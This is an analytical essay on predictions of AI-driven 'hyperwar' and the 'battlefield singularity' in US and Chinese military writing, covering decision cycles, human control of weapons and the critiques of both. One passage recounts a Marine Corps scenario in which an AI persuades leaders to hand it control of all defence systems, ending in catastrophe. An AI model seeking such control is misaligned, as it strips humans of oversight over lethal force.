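# Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity: predictions of war at machine speed in US and Chinese military thought

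## Decision speed and human control in military operations

Some American and Chinese military writers predict that artificial intelligence will make combat too fast for people to direct. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, call such a conflict hyperwar. In an extract printed by the magazine Force India, they define it as conflict in which human decisions are almost absent from the decision cycle, making responses nearly instantaneous. Some Chinese military writers anticipate a point at which human thought can no longer keep pace with combat. English readers know this idea as the "battlefield singularity", from the title of Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on AI and China's future military power.

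Judging predictions of war at machine speed requires knowing which decisions they cover, how long those decisions take now, and what a person contributes to them.

### Boyd's decision cycle

The "decision cycle" in Allen and Husain's definition comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who drew on his experience of air combat in Korea. Boyd described any contest as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of what one observes in light of what one already knows and expects. Acting changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. In the briefing slides that make up *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd argued that a side wins by working at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, by getting inside the adversary's loop. One of his examples was the American F-86 fighter against the Soviet-built MiG-15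 over Korea.

In a hypothetical chase between two fighter pilots, the pursuer needs three seconds to see what the other aircraft is doing, make sense of it, choose a reply and start his turn. The pilot in front needs two. If both start at the same moment, the pilot in front changes course after two, four and six seconds, and the pursuer after three, six and nine. Every turn the pursuer makes therefore answers a manoeuvre that the other pilot has already abandoned, and he overshoots. The pilot in front also acts on outdated information, but only in one cycle out of three. Boyd expected the slower side in such a contest to become confused, because its understanding of the situation never matches what it faces, and to overreact or underreact until it can no longer function.

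INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, published a complaint that readers often reduce Boyd to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. The introduction to the published *Discourse* explains that by rapidity Boyd also meant knowing when to slow down. The example above assumes that both pilots read the situation correctly, but orientation can go wrong, and a pilot or computer that misreads a turn in half a second just reaches the wrong answer sooner. Johnson (2022) builds on Boyd's emphasis on orientation to criticise the use of AI in command decisions, arguing that commanders draw on perception, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of novel situations. The loop nonetheless underpins the US military's architecture for joint all-domain command and control, according to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*.

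### The kill chain

Boyd's loop describes any decision. To strike a target, US forces follow a more specific procedure called the kill chain. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of targeting doctrine, divides it into six steps, and people make decisions in all of them.

| Step | What happens | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up something that may be a target | Whether to pursue it now, leave it to later planning, or discard it |
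| Fix | Staff turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where | Whether the identification is good enough, and how long the target will stay vulnerable |
| Track | Sensors follow it | Which sensors to keep on it, and what else must go unwatched |
| Target | Staff check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians, and match a weapon to the target | Whether to strike, and with what |
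| Engage | The order goes to a crew or unit, which attacks | Whether anything has changed that should stop the attack |
| Assess | Analysts make a first estimate of the damage | Whether to recommend another strike |

The decision to attack falls in the fourth step, which the manual admits can be slow because there are so many requirements to satisfy.

In *It's About Time*, Benitez (2017), an Air Force officer, recounts that US forces had a supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003. They re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had bombed the site. The bomber needed at most 12 minutes, so most of the hour passed before anyone sent it. Benitez does not break down those first 48 minutes. He adds that the strike was praised at the time as worthy of medals, and that such response times were routine by 2017.

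Much of that gain in speed came without removing people from decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance, give authority to whichever headquarters has the best information, and carry out steps in parallel. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can sometimes complete every step. In each case a person still decides, but earlier or at a lower rank.

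Benitez proposed going further, with a revised chain in which firing can happen at different points. A crew could launch an autonomous weapon first and let it find and fix a target on the way. The weapon would then either signal for approval or strike on approval given before launch. Approval before launch saves the most time, but a person must approve the attack before anyone knows which object the weapon will hit.

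Some of the time in a kill chain is the weapon's flight time, which does not depend on how quickly decisions are made. By Benitez's figures, a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. Better software will not shorten that flight, but it may let a controller redirect the missile along the way, as the US Navy has been able to do with one version of the Tomahawk since 2004.

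### Three meanings of speed

"Speed" in this debate can mean any of three quantities, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

One measure of decision speed is reaction time in a single engagement, the interval between detecting something and acting on it. In Baghdad that interval was an hour. An active protection system, which shoots down rockets just before they hit an armoured vehicle, must react far too quickly for a person to approve the shot.

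Another is the length of a planning cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish deliberate targeting, in which staffs select and schedule targets in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets identified too late for the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations. A planning cycle therefore takes roughly a day, which staffs spend collecting information, ranking targets, assigning aircraft and resolving conflicts between units. A program that drafted the next day's plan in ten minutes could shorten this cycle considerably without helping the crew of the armoured vehicle.

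Volume is the number of decisions a force handles in a day. Suppose that ten officers each review proposed targets for 12 hours a day and spend 20 minutes on each target. Together they review 360 a day. A commander who wants 720 can double the staff, which raises volume without making any single decision faster. Alternatively, software can propose 1,000 targets a day to the same ten officers, who then have about seven minutes for each. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come*, compares the problem to policing Twitter, where users were posting more than 500 million messages a day, more than even a large staff of human reviewers could have handled.

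Allen and Husain had at least two of these kinds of speed in mind. In the Force India extract, they attribute the novelty of hyperwar to the speed of automated decisions and "the concurrency of action", meaning the volume of things happening at once. Evidence for one kind of speed is weak evidence for another. A gun that reacts in a second does not show that a machine can plan a campaign, and a headquarters that approves a thousand targets a day may still take hours over each of them.

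### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control also use the image of a loop. Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets them out in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*.

A person is in the loop when the machine does part of the job and then waits for approval. Scharre's example is a long-range missile fired by one aircraft at another. The pilot cannot call it back after launch, but he chose its target. A person is on the loop when the machine acts without waiting for approval but the person watches and can stop it. The Aegis defence system on US warships has a wartime mode of this kind, in which it engages any incoming threat that fits set criteria. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, searches a wide area for enemy radars and attacks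 those that match its program. The people who launch it do not know which radars it will hit. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) still quotes definitions very close to Scharre's.

The labels apply to particular tasks rather than to whole machines. Scharre points out that it makes no sense to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A cruise missile, for example, steers itself to a target that a person picked. The degree of human control can even vary with the type of target. Zweibelson describes an air defence system that would fire on rockets by itself but refer anything as large as an aircraft to an operator.

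A person can also be formally in the loop but have no time to judge. Benitez's cruise missile covers ten miles a minute. If a ship's radar first detects it at ten miles, the crew has one minute, minus the time the ship's interceptor needs to fly out. If six missiles arrive together and one operator must approve every shot, he has at most ten seconds for each. He could press a button in that time, but he probably could not consider whether one of the six tracks is a friendly aircraft, and he would have to rely on the same screen that displayed it as a missile. Scharre's pilot has a milder version of this problem, since at long range he cannot see the other aircraft and depends on computer data about it, along with his understanding of the wider situation.

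A high volume of proposed targets also weakens human control. If the ten reviewing officers receive 10,000 a day, they have 43 seconds for each, though an official could still truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

A supervisor on the loop can shut down a malfunctioning system, but Scharre notes that operators may not realise it is malfunctioning until it has attacked something it should not have. In that case, the supervisor has no more influence over the first wrong attack than someone out of the loop.

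Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues against describing human control of autonomous weapons in terms of a "loop", because the word suggests continuous human oversight that even ordinary missiles lack. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on these weapons in 2023. He prefers to ask whether a responsible person made an informed decision before the use of force. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Horowitz sees human judgment in both the commander's decision to authorise the gun's use and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic.

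That is a fair description of the Phalanx, which defends one ship for a short time against objects that are plainly attacking it. But the account could also apply to a commander who released thousands of autonomous weapons over a whole region for a month, because that commander would also have made a decision beforehand. Horowitz's test would then depend entirely on how well informed that decision was. A war could pass this test and still fit Allen and Husain's definition of hyperwar. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and disagree about whether anyone controls it, because one looks for a human decision at each shot and the other accepts a decision about the mission.

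### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions, such as whether to fire at a missile, concern a particular fight. Operational decisions, such as which targets to attack this week or where to send the reserves, arrange many fights into a campaign. Strategic decisions settle what a war is for and whether to start, widen or end it. Allen and Husain's definition does not distinguish between these levels, but the prediction is far more plausible for tactical decisions than for strategic ones.

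At the tactical level, an incoming weapon sometimes leaves too little time for a human to respond. Scharre treats this as settled for active protection systems, and militaries have acted accordingly. Many other tactical decisions are less urgent, and a strike on a building can often wait an hour for a lawyer to review it. Tactical decisions also differ in how easily they can be automated. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that automation works best in "clean" surroundings, so ships and aircraft are easier for an automated system to target than whatever an autonomous tank might meet on the ground.

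The planning cycle sets the pace of operational decisions. Staffs are under pressure from the volume of work and from an opponent who may be planning faster. AI could relieve much of both pressures, but fuel, ammunition and troops still move at the speed of trucks and ships. Johnson's objection about orientation is also strongest at this level and above, where the hard part is working out what the enemy is trying to do.

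The prediction is weakest for strategic decisions. Even the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, which predicts a secondary role for people in future combat, holds that people will still make strategic decisions while tactical ones become automatic. Zweibelson is less sure. He expects people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two, but thinks that machines with general intelligence, which he calls hypothetical, might then take over strategy as well.

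The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that the results of many tactical strikes add up to operational and strategic effects. If automated systems fought a hundred engagements before a head of government heard about the first, a person would still decide whether to widen the war or stop it. But by then ships would have been sunk, and the other side's leaders would be under pressure to respond.

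## Hyperwar in American military writing

American military writers used the word "hyperwar" about 25 years before Allen and Husain applied it to artificial intelligence. They were describing the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, in which people chose the targets and flew the bombers. Allen and Husain kept the older idea of striking many targets at once and added a prediction that machines would make nearly all the decisions.

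### The Gulf War meaning

Soon after the Gulf War, Thomas Kearney and Rosanne Bailey wrote an article for *Defense News* titled "Combat Enters Hyperwar Era". *Hyperwar: The Legacy of Desert Storm*, an unsigned and unfinished draft chapter from about 1992, uses their term and lists six characteristics of hyperwar: surprise, intensity, lethality, scope, mass and "decapitation", meaning attacks on leaders and their means of giving orders. Coalition aircraft flew more than 1,300 combat sorties in the first 24 hours. They hit every category of target at nearly the same time, whereas earlier campaigns had worked through one category before starting on the next. The list of strategic targets grew from about 30 in July 1990 to 400 when the war began, then almost doubled once commanders saw how much they could hit.

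Colonel John Warden of the US Air Force, one of the campaign's main planners, turned this into a theory. In their edited collection *Battlefield of the Future*, Schneider and Grinter summarise his view that an enemy is a system of five rings: leadership, energy and resources, infrastructure, population, and armed forces. By attacking all five together, an air force could paralyse a country without first wearing down its army. In his own chapter, Warden writes of a "hyperwar arsenal" that only the United States possessed and other states could not afford.

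The collection also includes a reply by another Air Force colonel, Richard Szafranski, who doubted that any of this was new. He argued that commanders had long tried to combine simultaneous attacks and strike enemy leaders, and that the American plan for all-out nuclear war had provided for "parallel war and hyperwar" well before Warden proposed his rings model. Szafranski also thought the method was suited to attacking smaller industrial states but would achieve little against terrorists or insurgents.

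Even when people made the decisions, aircraft could strike faster than anyone learned the results of earlier strikes. According to the draft chapter, which takes much of its evidence from press reports, coalition aircraft bombed several targets that were already in ruins. The first raid on the al-Hartha power plant in Basra shut it down. Aircraft bombed it 13 times in all, the last time half an hour before the ceasefire, reportedly because it was the standard alternative for pilots who could not reach their main target. Meanwhile, pilots regularly flew past sites that later proved central to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. If these reports are right, damage assessment, the last step of the kill chain, was the bottleneck, and faster decisions to strike would have made it worse.

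The draft also notes that the precision bombs of 1991 needed a person to mark each target, usually with a laser, and it predicts munitions that would find moving armoured vehicles by themselves. Thomas Adams, a retired Army officer, took this idea much further in 2001 in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. In "Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking", he argued that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and that they would operate in surroundings too complex for people to follow. Allen and Husain's article made the same core prediction 16 years later.

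Allen and Husain write that "hyperwar" was in use during the Second World War, when it conveyed the global scale of the fighting and its many simultaneous theatres. They give no example or source for this. They do not mention the Gulf War usage, although it is much closer to their own.

### The 2017 definition

The U.S. Naval Institute published Allen and Husain's article, "On Hyperwar", in its magazine *Proceedings* in 2017. Their definition does not specify how few human decisions count as "almost entirely absent", but the rest of the article suggests that they measure human involvement by the number of decisions people make. They write that people will supply broad instructions, while machines plan, act, adapt and make thousands of individual decisions without further input. By that measure, a commander who gives one order that leads to 5,000 machine decisions has made about 0.02 per cent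 of the total, though his may have mattered most.

By this standard, hyperwar has existed on a very small scale since 1980, for the few seconds at a time that a Phalanx gun fires on automatic. The prediction is a claim about the future only if it covers most of what a military does. Allen and Husain intend it that broadly, as they expect people to drop out of "the vast majority of processes" that waging war has required.

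Allen and Husain are less consistent about which level of decision they mean. At the tactical level, they expect the decision cycle to shrink to fractions of a second. At the operational and strategic levels, they describe a human commander who sees more and decides sooner because machines have sorted the information. But elsewhere in the article they promise a practically infinite supply of "tactical, operational, and strategic decision making" from software. Many officers would accept the milder claim that machines will fight while people command with better tools. Allen and Husain give no separate argument for the stronger claim that machines will also command.

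### Four claimed effects

The article predicts four effects of automated decisions, including unlimited command capacity. People can make only so many decisions before they need rest, whereas a developer can copy a program onto as many cheap computers as a force can buy. The argument is sound with regard to the volume of decisions, but the copies also share the same faults, so if a program mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a missile launcher, a thousand copies will make that mistake in the same minute.

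As an example of how human judgment fails, Allen and Husain credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with showing that a lack of glucose could lead judges to decide appeals wrongly. They appear to mean *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study that Kahneman described but did not conduct. It examined about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole judges, who granted around 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by its end. The rate recovered after a food break. The researchers did not measure the judges' glucose and could not tell which rulings were wrong.

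Critics offered other explanations for the pattern. In 2011 Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that much of the pattern could arise if judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer. Allen and Husain hardly need the study of judges to show that fatigue harms decisions, since nobody disputes that exhausted officers decide badly. But this does not show that software deliberates well.

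Another effect is simultaneous action, which Allen and Husain also call perfect coordination. A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger at the point of attack and finishes before help arrives. Suppose 1,000 defenders hold ten posts, with 100 at each. An attacker with only 300 drones could outnumber the defenders three to one at each post by striking the posts in turn. Allen and Husain argue that machines could work out where to strike, gather the drones, attack and disperse far faster than a human staff could organize the same attack.

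The argument in this example assumes that the drones can fly between posts sooner than the defenders can drive, which depends on engines as well as decisions. It also assumes that the sensors locate the defenders correctly and that the attacker loses few drones at each post. A defender with similar software would be moving its own forces by the same methods. Allen and Husain list jamming among the weaknesses of remotely piloted drones, and a swarm that coordinates by radio would also be vulnerable to it.

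Allen and Husain also expect simpler logistics. Robots do not eat or need medical evacuation, only energy and ammunition, they write, so an autonomous force could shift some of its strength from support to fighting. They give no figures, and they leave out spare parts, repair crews and the transport that brings short-range drones within reach of the enemy.

The last effect is instant transfer of skill. A veteran pilot cannot instantly pass his experience to a recruit, but engineers can copy a trained neural network from one aircraft to another, or replace a network trained to attack air defences with one trained for air combat. Losing an aircraft then means losing only hardware. Copying a network is easy, but it is harder to know whether the skill will carry over. The successes that Allen and Husain cite come from driverless cars and the game of Go, which has fixed rules and a board that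 both players can see, while an enemy in war hides and changes his methods.

Of the four effects, only simultaneous action depends mainly on speed. Unlimited command capacity concerns volume, and easier supply or copied skill would help even an army that made decisions slowly. An army could therefore have good reasons to buy autonomous systems even if the prediction about speed were wrong.

### The two ships

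Two short stories about American destroyers frame the article. In the first, set on 2 January 2018, an undetected cyber attack blinds the ship's sensors and locks its crew out of many of its defences. A swarm of autonomous weapons follows, and the sailors cannot respond in the seconds available. The attack is over in minutes, and the wounded captain orders his crew to abandon ship.

On 28 May 2027 a newer ship, the USS Infinity, faces a similar attack. Its AI system defeats the cyber attack within microseconds, infers that a larger attack is coming, warns the fleet and calls the crew to battle stations. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks that his weapons are ready and launches the ship's "antiswarm batteries" with a sweep of his hand. Autonomous aircraft then fight one another without further orders. Some attackers get through and kill members of the crew, but the ship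 survives.

Even in the story Allen and Husain wrote to show what hyperwar would be like, a person starts the machine battle. The captain has wide authority to engage because the threat level is high. He approves the use of the batteries and lets them select individual targets, while his weapons officer separately activates the guns and other close-range defences. Horowitz would probably find human judgment here, as he does when a Phalanx operator switches the gun to automatic.

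The captain later draws a harsher lesson, that people nearly lost the ship at almost every point where they had to act. Nothing in Allen and Husain's account of the battle supports this. He gives his order in time, and the damage comes from weapons that the automated defences failed to stop.

The comparison between the two ships has a similar flaw, because it does not show how much faster decisions contributed. The destroyer of 2018 could not detect the approaching swarm or use many of its own weapons, and a computer able to decide in a microsecond would not have detected the swarm either. The ship of 2027 makes faster decisions, but it also has working sensors, working weapons and an entirely new defensive system.

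An author can write fiction of this kind to support any lesson. Allen and Husain's ship survives because machines took over the fight, but *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from the Marine Corps University, includes a scenario in which giving machines control brings down civilisation. In this scenario, set on 27 May 2030, an American machine with human-level general intelligence persuades the country's leaders to give it control of all defence systems. Within 12 hours its Chinese counterpart judges this a near-certain threat and retaliates worldwide. The two machines destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology.

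### Commercial ties and later restatements

When Husain wrote about hyperwar, he was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, a company that sold AI, and Allen sat on its board. The Naval Institute disclosed both roles in its author notes. In an interview reported in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain discussed both his forecast and his company's products, comparing its program for predicting machine failures to building R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot. He later said that SparkCognition worked in 2018 on simulated air defence by several aircraft. This doesn't make the prediction false, but Allen and Husain were urging the United States to invest in the kind of technology their company was developing, so their confidence is weak evidence without results from people who had no commercial interest.

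The two men repeated their central passage almost word for word in the extract printed by Force India. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War* (2021), Husain restated the claim with a small hedge, writing that automation would "eventually" minimise human control over most decisions. He also described how a machine might plan a battle. Staffs already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces and estimate who would win. Husain proposed dividing the battlefield into a grid, making the comparison separately for every cell and every short interval of time, and letting a program search for the moves that do the most damage for the least loss. A grid of 100 by 100 has 10,000 cells, and no staff could recalculate them every minute. The program could make far more comparisons and plan much faster, provided that it knew what was in each cell, which enemies try to prevent.

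Husain cited recent wars as evidence, along with a 2020 contest in which software beat a human pilot in simulated F-16 dogfights. He claimed that most of the scenarios in a book on hyperwar he wrote with Allen "have already come to pass". In one, drones attacked oil installations, as happened at Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia. In another, old aircraft were converted into drones, as China had done with its J-6 and J-7 fighters.

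These events show that cheap unmanned aircraft were spreading, and Husain makes a good case on cost. By his figures, an attack helicopter sold for $100 million or more, while the Turkish TB2 drone that Azerbaijan used against Armenia cost about $2 million. But he also says the TB2s had pilots hundreds of miles away, and in 2017 he and Allen had dismissed such drones as a useful arrangement that merely moved the human pilot somewhere else. Neither the TB2 nor the conversion of old fighters is an example of war without human decisions.

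### The argument in 2026

By 2026 American writers were making the same prediction under several names. The website Big Think had used "Hyperwar" in the headline of an extract from a book by Scharre, though Scharre himself writes of a "singularity" in warfare. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, speaks of a "battlefield singularity" and does not use the older word "hyperwar".

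In *Humanity's Last Order*, an essay of 24 August, Lacey (2026) makes a more extreme claim than Allen and Husain. He writes that AI will entirely control military operations in wars after 2030, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any country that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. He says this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that match or surpass people at every cognitive task and can improve themselves. Citing the heads of AI companies, he expects AGI by 2035 at the latest.

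Lacey later writes that it would make little difference to military planners if AGI never arrived. He believes that an AI with such abilities in warfare alone is "inevitable" and might appear before Christmas. But AGI's absence would make little difference only if a specialised system is enough for his propositions. If they require AGI, even a delay of decades would matter a great deal. He expects the specialised system because the US military has recorded thousands of exercises, tests and simulations on which to train it. However, such training teaches a system to win exercises, and Lacey concedes that AGI systems might collapse when they meet something outside their training data.

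Most of the essay is a scenario that Lacey asks readers to judge by its plausibility. In it, millions of software agents attack enemy networks in the first seconds of a war, while thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, attack by air, land and sea. Cheap drones go first and report what destroyed them, and assault swarms follow. When a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones on the first target, a program reassigns the rest. Lacey recalls that soldiers also scoffed at Jan Bloch, who foresaw trench warfare before 1914. Bloch's case shows that a strange forecast can come true, though many do not.

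Lacey argues that human supervision means defeat because, when two forces both have AGI, the side that pauses for a person will be shattered while it waits. This follows if the forces are otherwise equal and the machines' decisions are sound. But a pause that stops a swarm from attacking the wrong target could be worth the delay, and Lacey does not compare that benefit with the risk of waiting.

In his account, people keep two large decisions. One is whether to start the war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. Yet he also wants military systems to defend themselves without human approval once an enemy attacks. That requires determining that an attack has begun, the same judgment that was mistaken in past false alarms.

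The other human decision is the "commander's intent", ordinarily a short statement of what the commander wants to achieve, which lets subordinates adapt when the plan fails. The "last order" of Lacey's title is a version that runs to perhaps tens of thousands of pages, written by staff officers and AI before the war. It spells out every moral restraint because the machines will have none of their own. Szafranski's comparison with the nuclear war plan fits Lacey's order better than it fitted Warden's bombing, since people do most of the thinking for both the order and the nuclear plan in advance, then set the whole thing in motion at once.

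Lacey gives the machines wide discretion within that intent. If losses in the Taiwan Strait were heavy, he writes, the machines might move forces elsewhere or abandon operations there. For the United States, that could amount to giving up Taiwan, which is a strategic decision. Unless the staff had foreseen this case and a president had settled it beforehand, a program would make that decision during the battle.

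Tadross and Jonker (2026) stop short of Lacey's conclusion. Their paper, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, announced a plan from Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the Pentagon. They complain that war plans take two years to write, and propose AI agents that would test options in thousands of simulations overnight. People would move from in the loop to on the loop, but the aim is to give a human commander better choices sooner. They compare the advantage to making three chess moves for every one of the opponent's. The paper is a sales pitch, like Husain's, but it mostly offers a shorter planning cycle, which the Pentagon could measure.

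Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, also builds on commander's intent but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about responsibility. He wants the Pentagon to organise AI agents into units under human commanders who own every risk, because an agent cannot answer for what it does. He would let agents work while their commander is out of contact, but only after they have qualified on real missions, because their abilities are so uneven. He reports that in tests by the research organisation METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. That failure matters more than the successes for a force that has given up the power to intervene.

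Lacey opens with the American air war against Iran, in which he says AI helped plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days. But John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, published three days after Lacey's essay, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in that campaign, even with AI's help. Szafranski had raised a similar doubt about Warden, asking whether hitting everything at once is decisive against every kind of enemy.

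### Which claims could be tested

Some of these predictions have dates, but mostly in fictional scenarios. Allen and Husain set the USS Infinity's battle on 28 May 2027, less than eight months away as of October 2026. They offered it as an illustration, so the absence of such a battle that day would not refute them. The claims that they and Lacey argue for are harder to tie to a date, though several could be tested.

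| Claim | Date | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The side with more automated decisions has the decisive edge in tactical combat (Allen and Husain) | None | Repeated exercises between equal forces, one of which needs human approval to fire |
| Autonomous forces need less support (Allen and Husain) | None | Counts of support staff and cargo for drone units and crewed units doing the same job |
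| Skill passes instantly from one machine to another (Allen and Husain) | None | Performance of a copied program in an aircraft or a setting that is new to it |
| "In time, AI will win" (Husain) | None | Nothing, since any failure can count as too early |
| An AI with AGI-level ability in warfare may arrive before Christmas (Lacey) | December 2026 | Unclear, since Lacey does not specify what such a system would have to do |
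| AI controls the decisive early battles, and countries that keep people on the loop lose (Lacey) | After 2030 | A war between two such forces, or wargames that vary only the human role |

The exercise in the top row would come closest to testing the central claim without a war. Husain's dogfight contest was not such a test, because it set a pilot against a program instead of comparing the same program with and without a person who had to approve its shots.

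## The battlefield singularity in Chinese military writing

Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, based her 2017 report on Chinese newspapers, journals, patents and government plans. Most of it surveys how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, might use AI. The prediction of a battlefield singularity, which gives the report its title, takes up one sentence of the summary and about a page of the main text. There Kania attributes it to "certain PLA thinkers", but her four endnotes for it all cite the same article, by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College.

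Chen published the article on China Military Online, the PLA's news site, on 18 March 2016. Kania translates its title as "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". By her account, Chen expected AI and "human-machine integration" (人机融合) to speed up decisions and operations until the human mind could no longer keep up, a point he called a singularity (奇点). Commanders would then move from "in the loop" (人在回路中) to "on the loop" (人在回路上), keeping the ultimate authority to decide without taking part in each decision. Machines would do most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded.

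"Singularity" usually means the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. Chen's version requires only that machines outpace humans in combat, which a program far less intelligent than a lieutenant could do. A battlefield singularity could therefore arrive without AGI, and much earlier in some kinds of fighting than in others.

Chen's description of the commander is harder to reconcile with his prediction. Suppose a group of drones revises its plan every two seconds and an officer needs a minute to understand what they are doing. By the time he objects to a plan, the drones have revised it 30 times. He can still recall them or change their orders, so he keeps authority over the operation. But he cannot supervise each attack, which a person on the loop is supposed to do.

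Chen wrote more than a year before Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar", so he did not take the idea from them. But the American and Chinese predictions are not fully independent. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the time for regaining a military lead through AI and robotics, and Kania found that they had adapted most of their ideas about combining people and machines from American writing. Her report then brought Chen's idea to the United States, where Lacey now also writes of a "battlefield singularity". Agreement between American and Chinese writers is therefore weaker evidence for their predictions than if each side had reached them independently.

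### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls war in the age of AI "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), a term from a theory that divides modern war into stages. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida, 2020), a Japanese study of the PLA's views on AI, traces the theory to works such as the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. In the "mechanized" stage, armies destroy each other with matter and energy. The "informatized" stage adds networks and sensors, and in the "intelligentized" stage AI becomes as central as information technology is now.

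Suppose a column of tanks is crossing a river. In a mechanized war, a scout sees it and radios headquarters. In an informatized war, a drone films it, and the pictures reach every headquarters at once, along with thousands of others that nobody has time to look at. In an intelligentized war, software finds the tanks in those pictures, estimates where they are heading and proposes which unit should fire.

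The term is much older than the recent excitement about AI. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, published a book on the subject in the early 2000s, and Kania (2021) cites him in her study of how the PLA innovates. Official use came later. Koichiro Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that Xi Jinping mentioned intelligentization three times at the October 2022 Party congress, whereas the concept was absent from the 2017 congress. Writing in Taiwan, Chai and Hsieh (2024) thought in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* that the PLA might change its basic guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. They also judged that American technology controls would keep China behind the United States in military AI for the time being.

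An officer can believe in intelligentized warfare without expecting the battlefield singularity. The PLA writers whom Iida studied mostly expect people and machines to decide together, with unmanned systems on the front line and people handling strategy and commanding campaigns. Some Chinese scholars outside the PLA expect even less change. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, describe current AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They think it will speed up Boyd's cycle and make forces less dependent on central command, but that war will still be informatized war, fought with smarter units.

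### AlphaGo and hybrid intelligence

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Chen's article appeared three days after the last game. Within weeks the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop where participants from the PLA's leading academies discussed what the match meant for command. Kania argues that the match shaped the PLA's early thinking about AI more than any war had.

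AlphaGo impressed these officers because they saw Go as a model of command. In a 2017 *PLA Daily* commentary that Kania quotes, two writers compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. Most people already accepted that computers could calculate faster than a staff officer, but AlphaGo appeared to be good at strategy. This may help explain why PLA writers emphasize AI for headquarters so heavily, whereas Allen and Husain's strongest case was for tactical uses. PLA researchers also studied Deep Green, an American project of the 2000s meant to generate plans for a commander and predict their results.

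In 2023 some PLA authors took the analogy further. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to Takagi, these authors inferred that AI could likewise foresee future wars without learning from past ones. But war has no fixed rules like Go's, so a program trained in a simulator learns only the simulator's rules. If those rules set a missile's hit rate too high, the program will learn to rely on that missile, and playing more games will not correct the mistake.

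Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the most senior officer in Kania's account, ran the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. In 2017 he predicted a "profound military revolution" and warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". But he held that the highest form of intelligence would be a hybrid of human and machine (人机混合), and he did not expect machines to replace people.

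If Liu is right, removing people from decisions makes the decisions worse. Chen could still be right about speed, because the best combination of people and machines may depend on the time available. With ten minutes to choose a target, an officer and a program together may do better than the program alone, but with ten seconds the officer may only hinder the program. Liu's remark, as Kania reports it, does not cover decisions that must be made that quickly.

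### Whether the PLA is readier to remove people

Kania suggested that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop to gain an advantage. One of her reasons was that American officials worried about the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, while PLA writers had said relatively little about either. Another was that senior PLA officers tend to keep decisions for themselves. Information technology has helped them bypass intermediate headquarters and direct individual units, a habit known as "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Commanders who distrust their subordinates might prefer a machine that follows its program.

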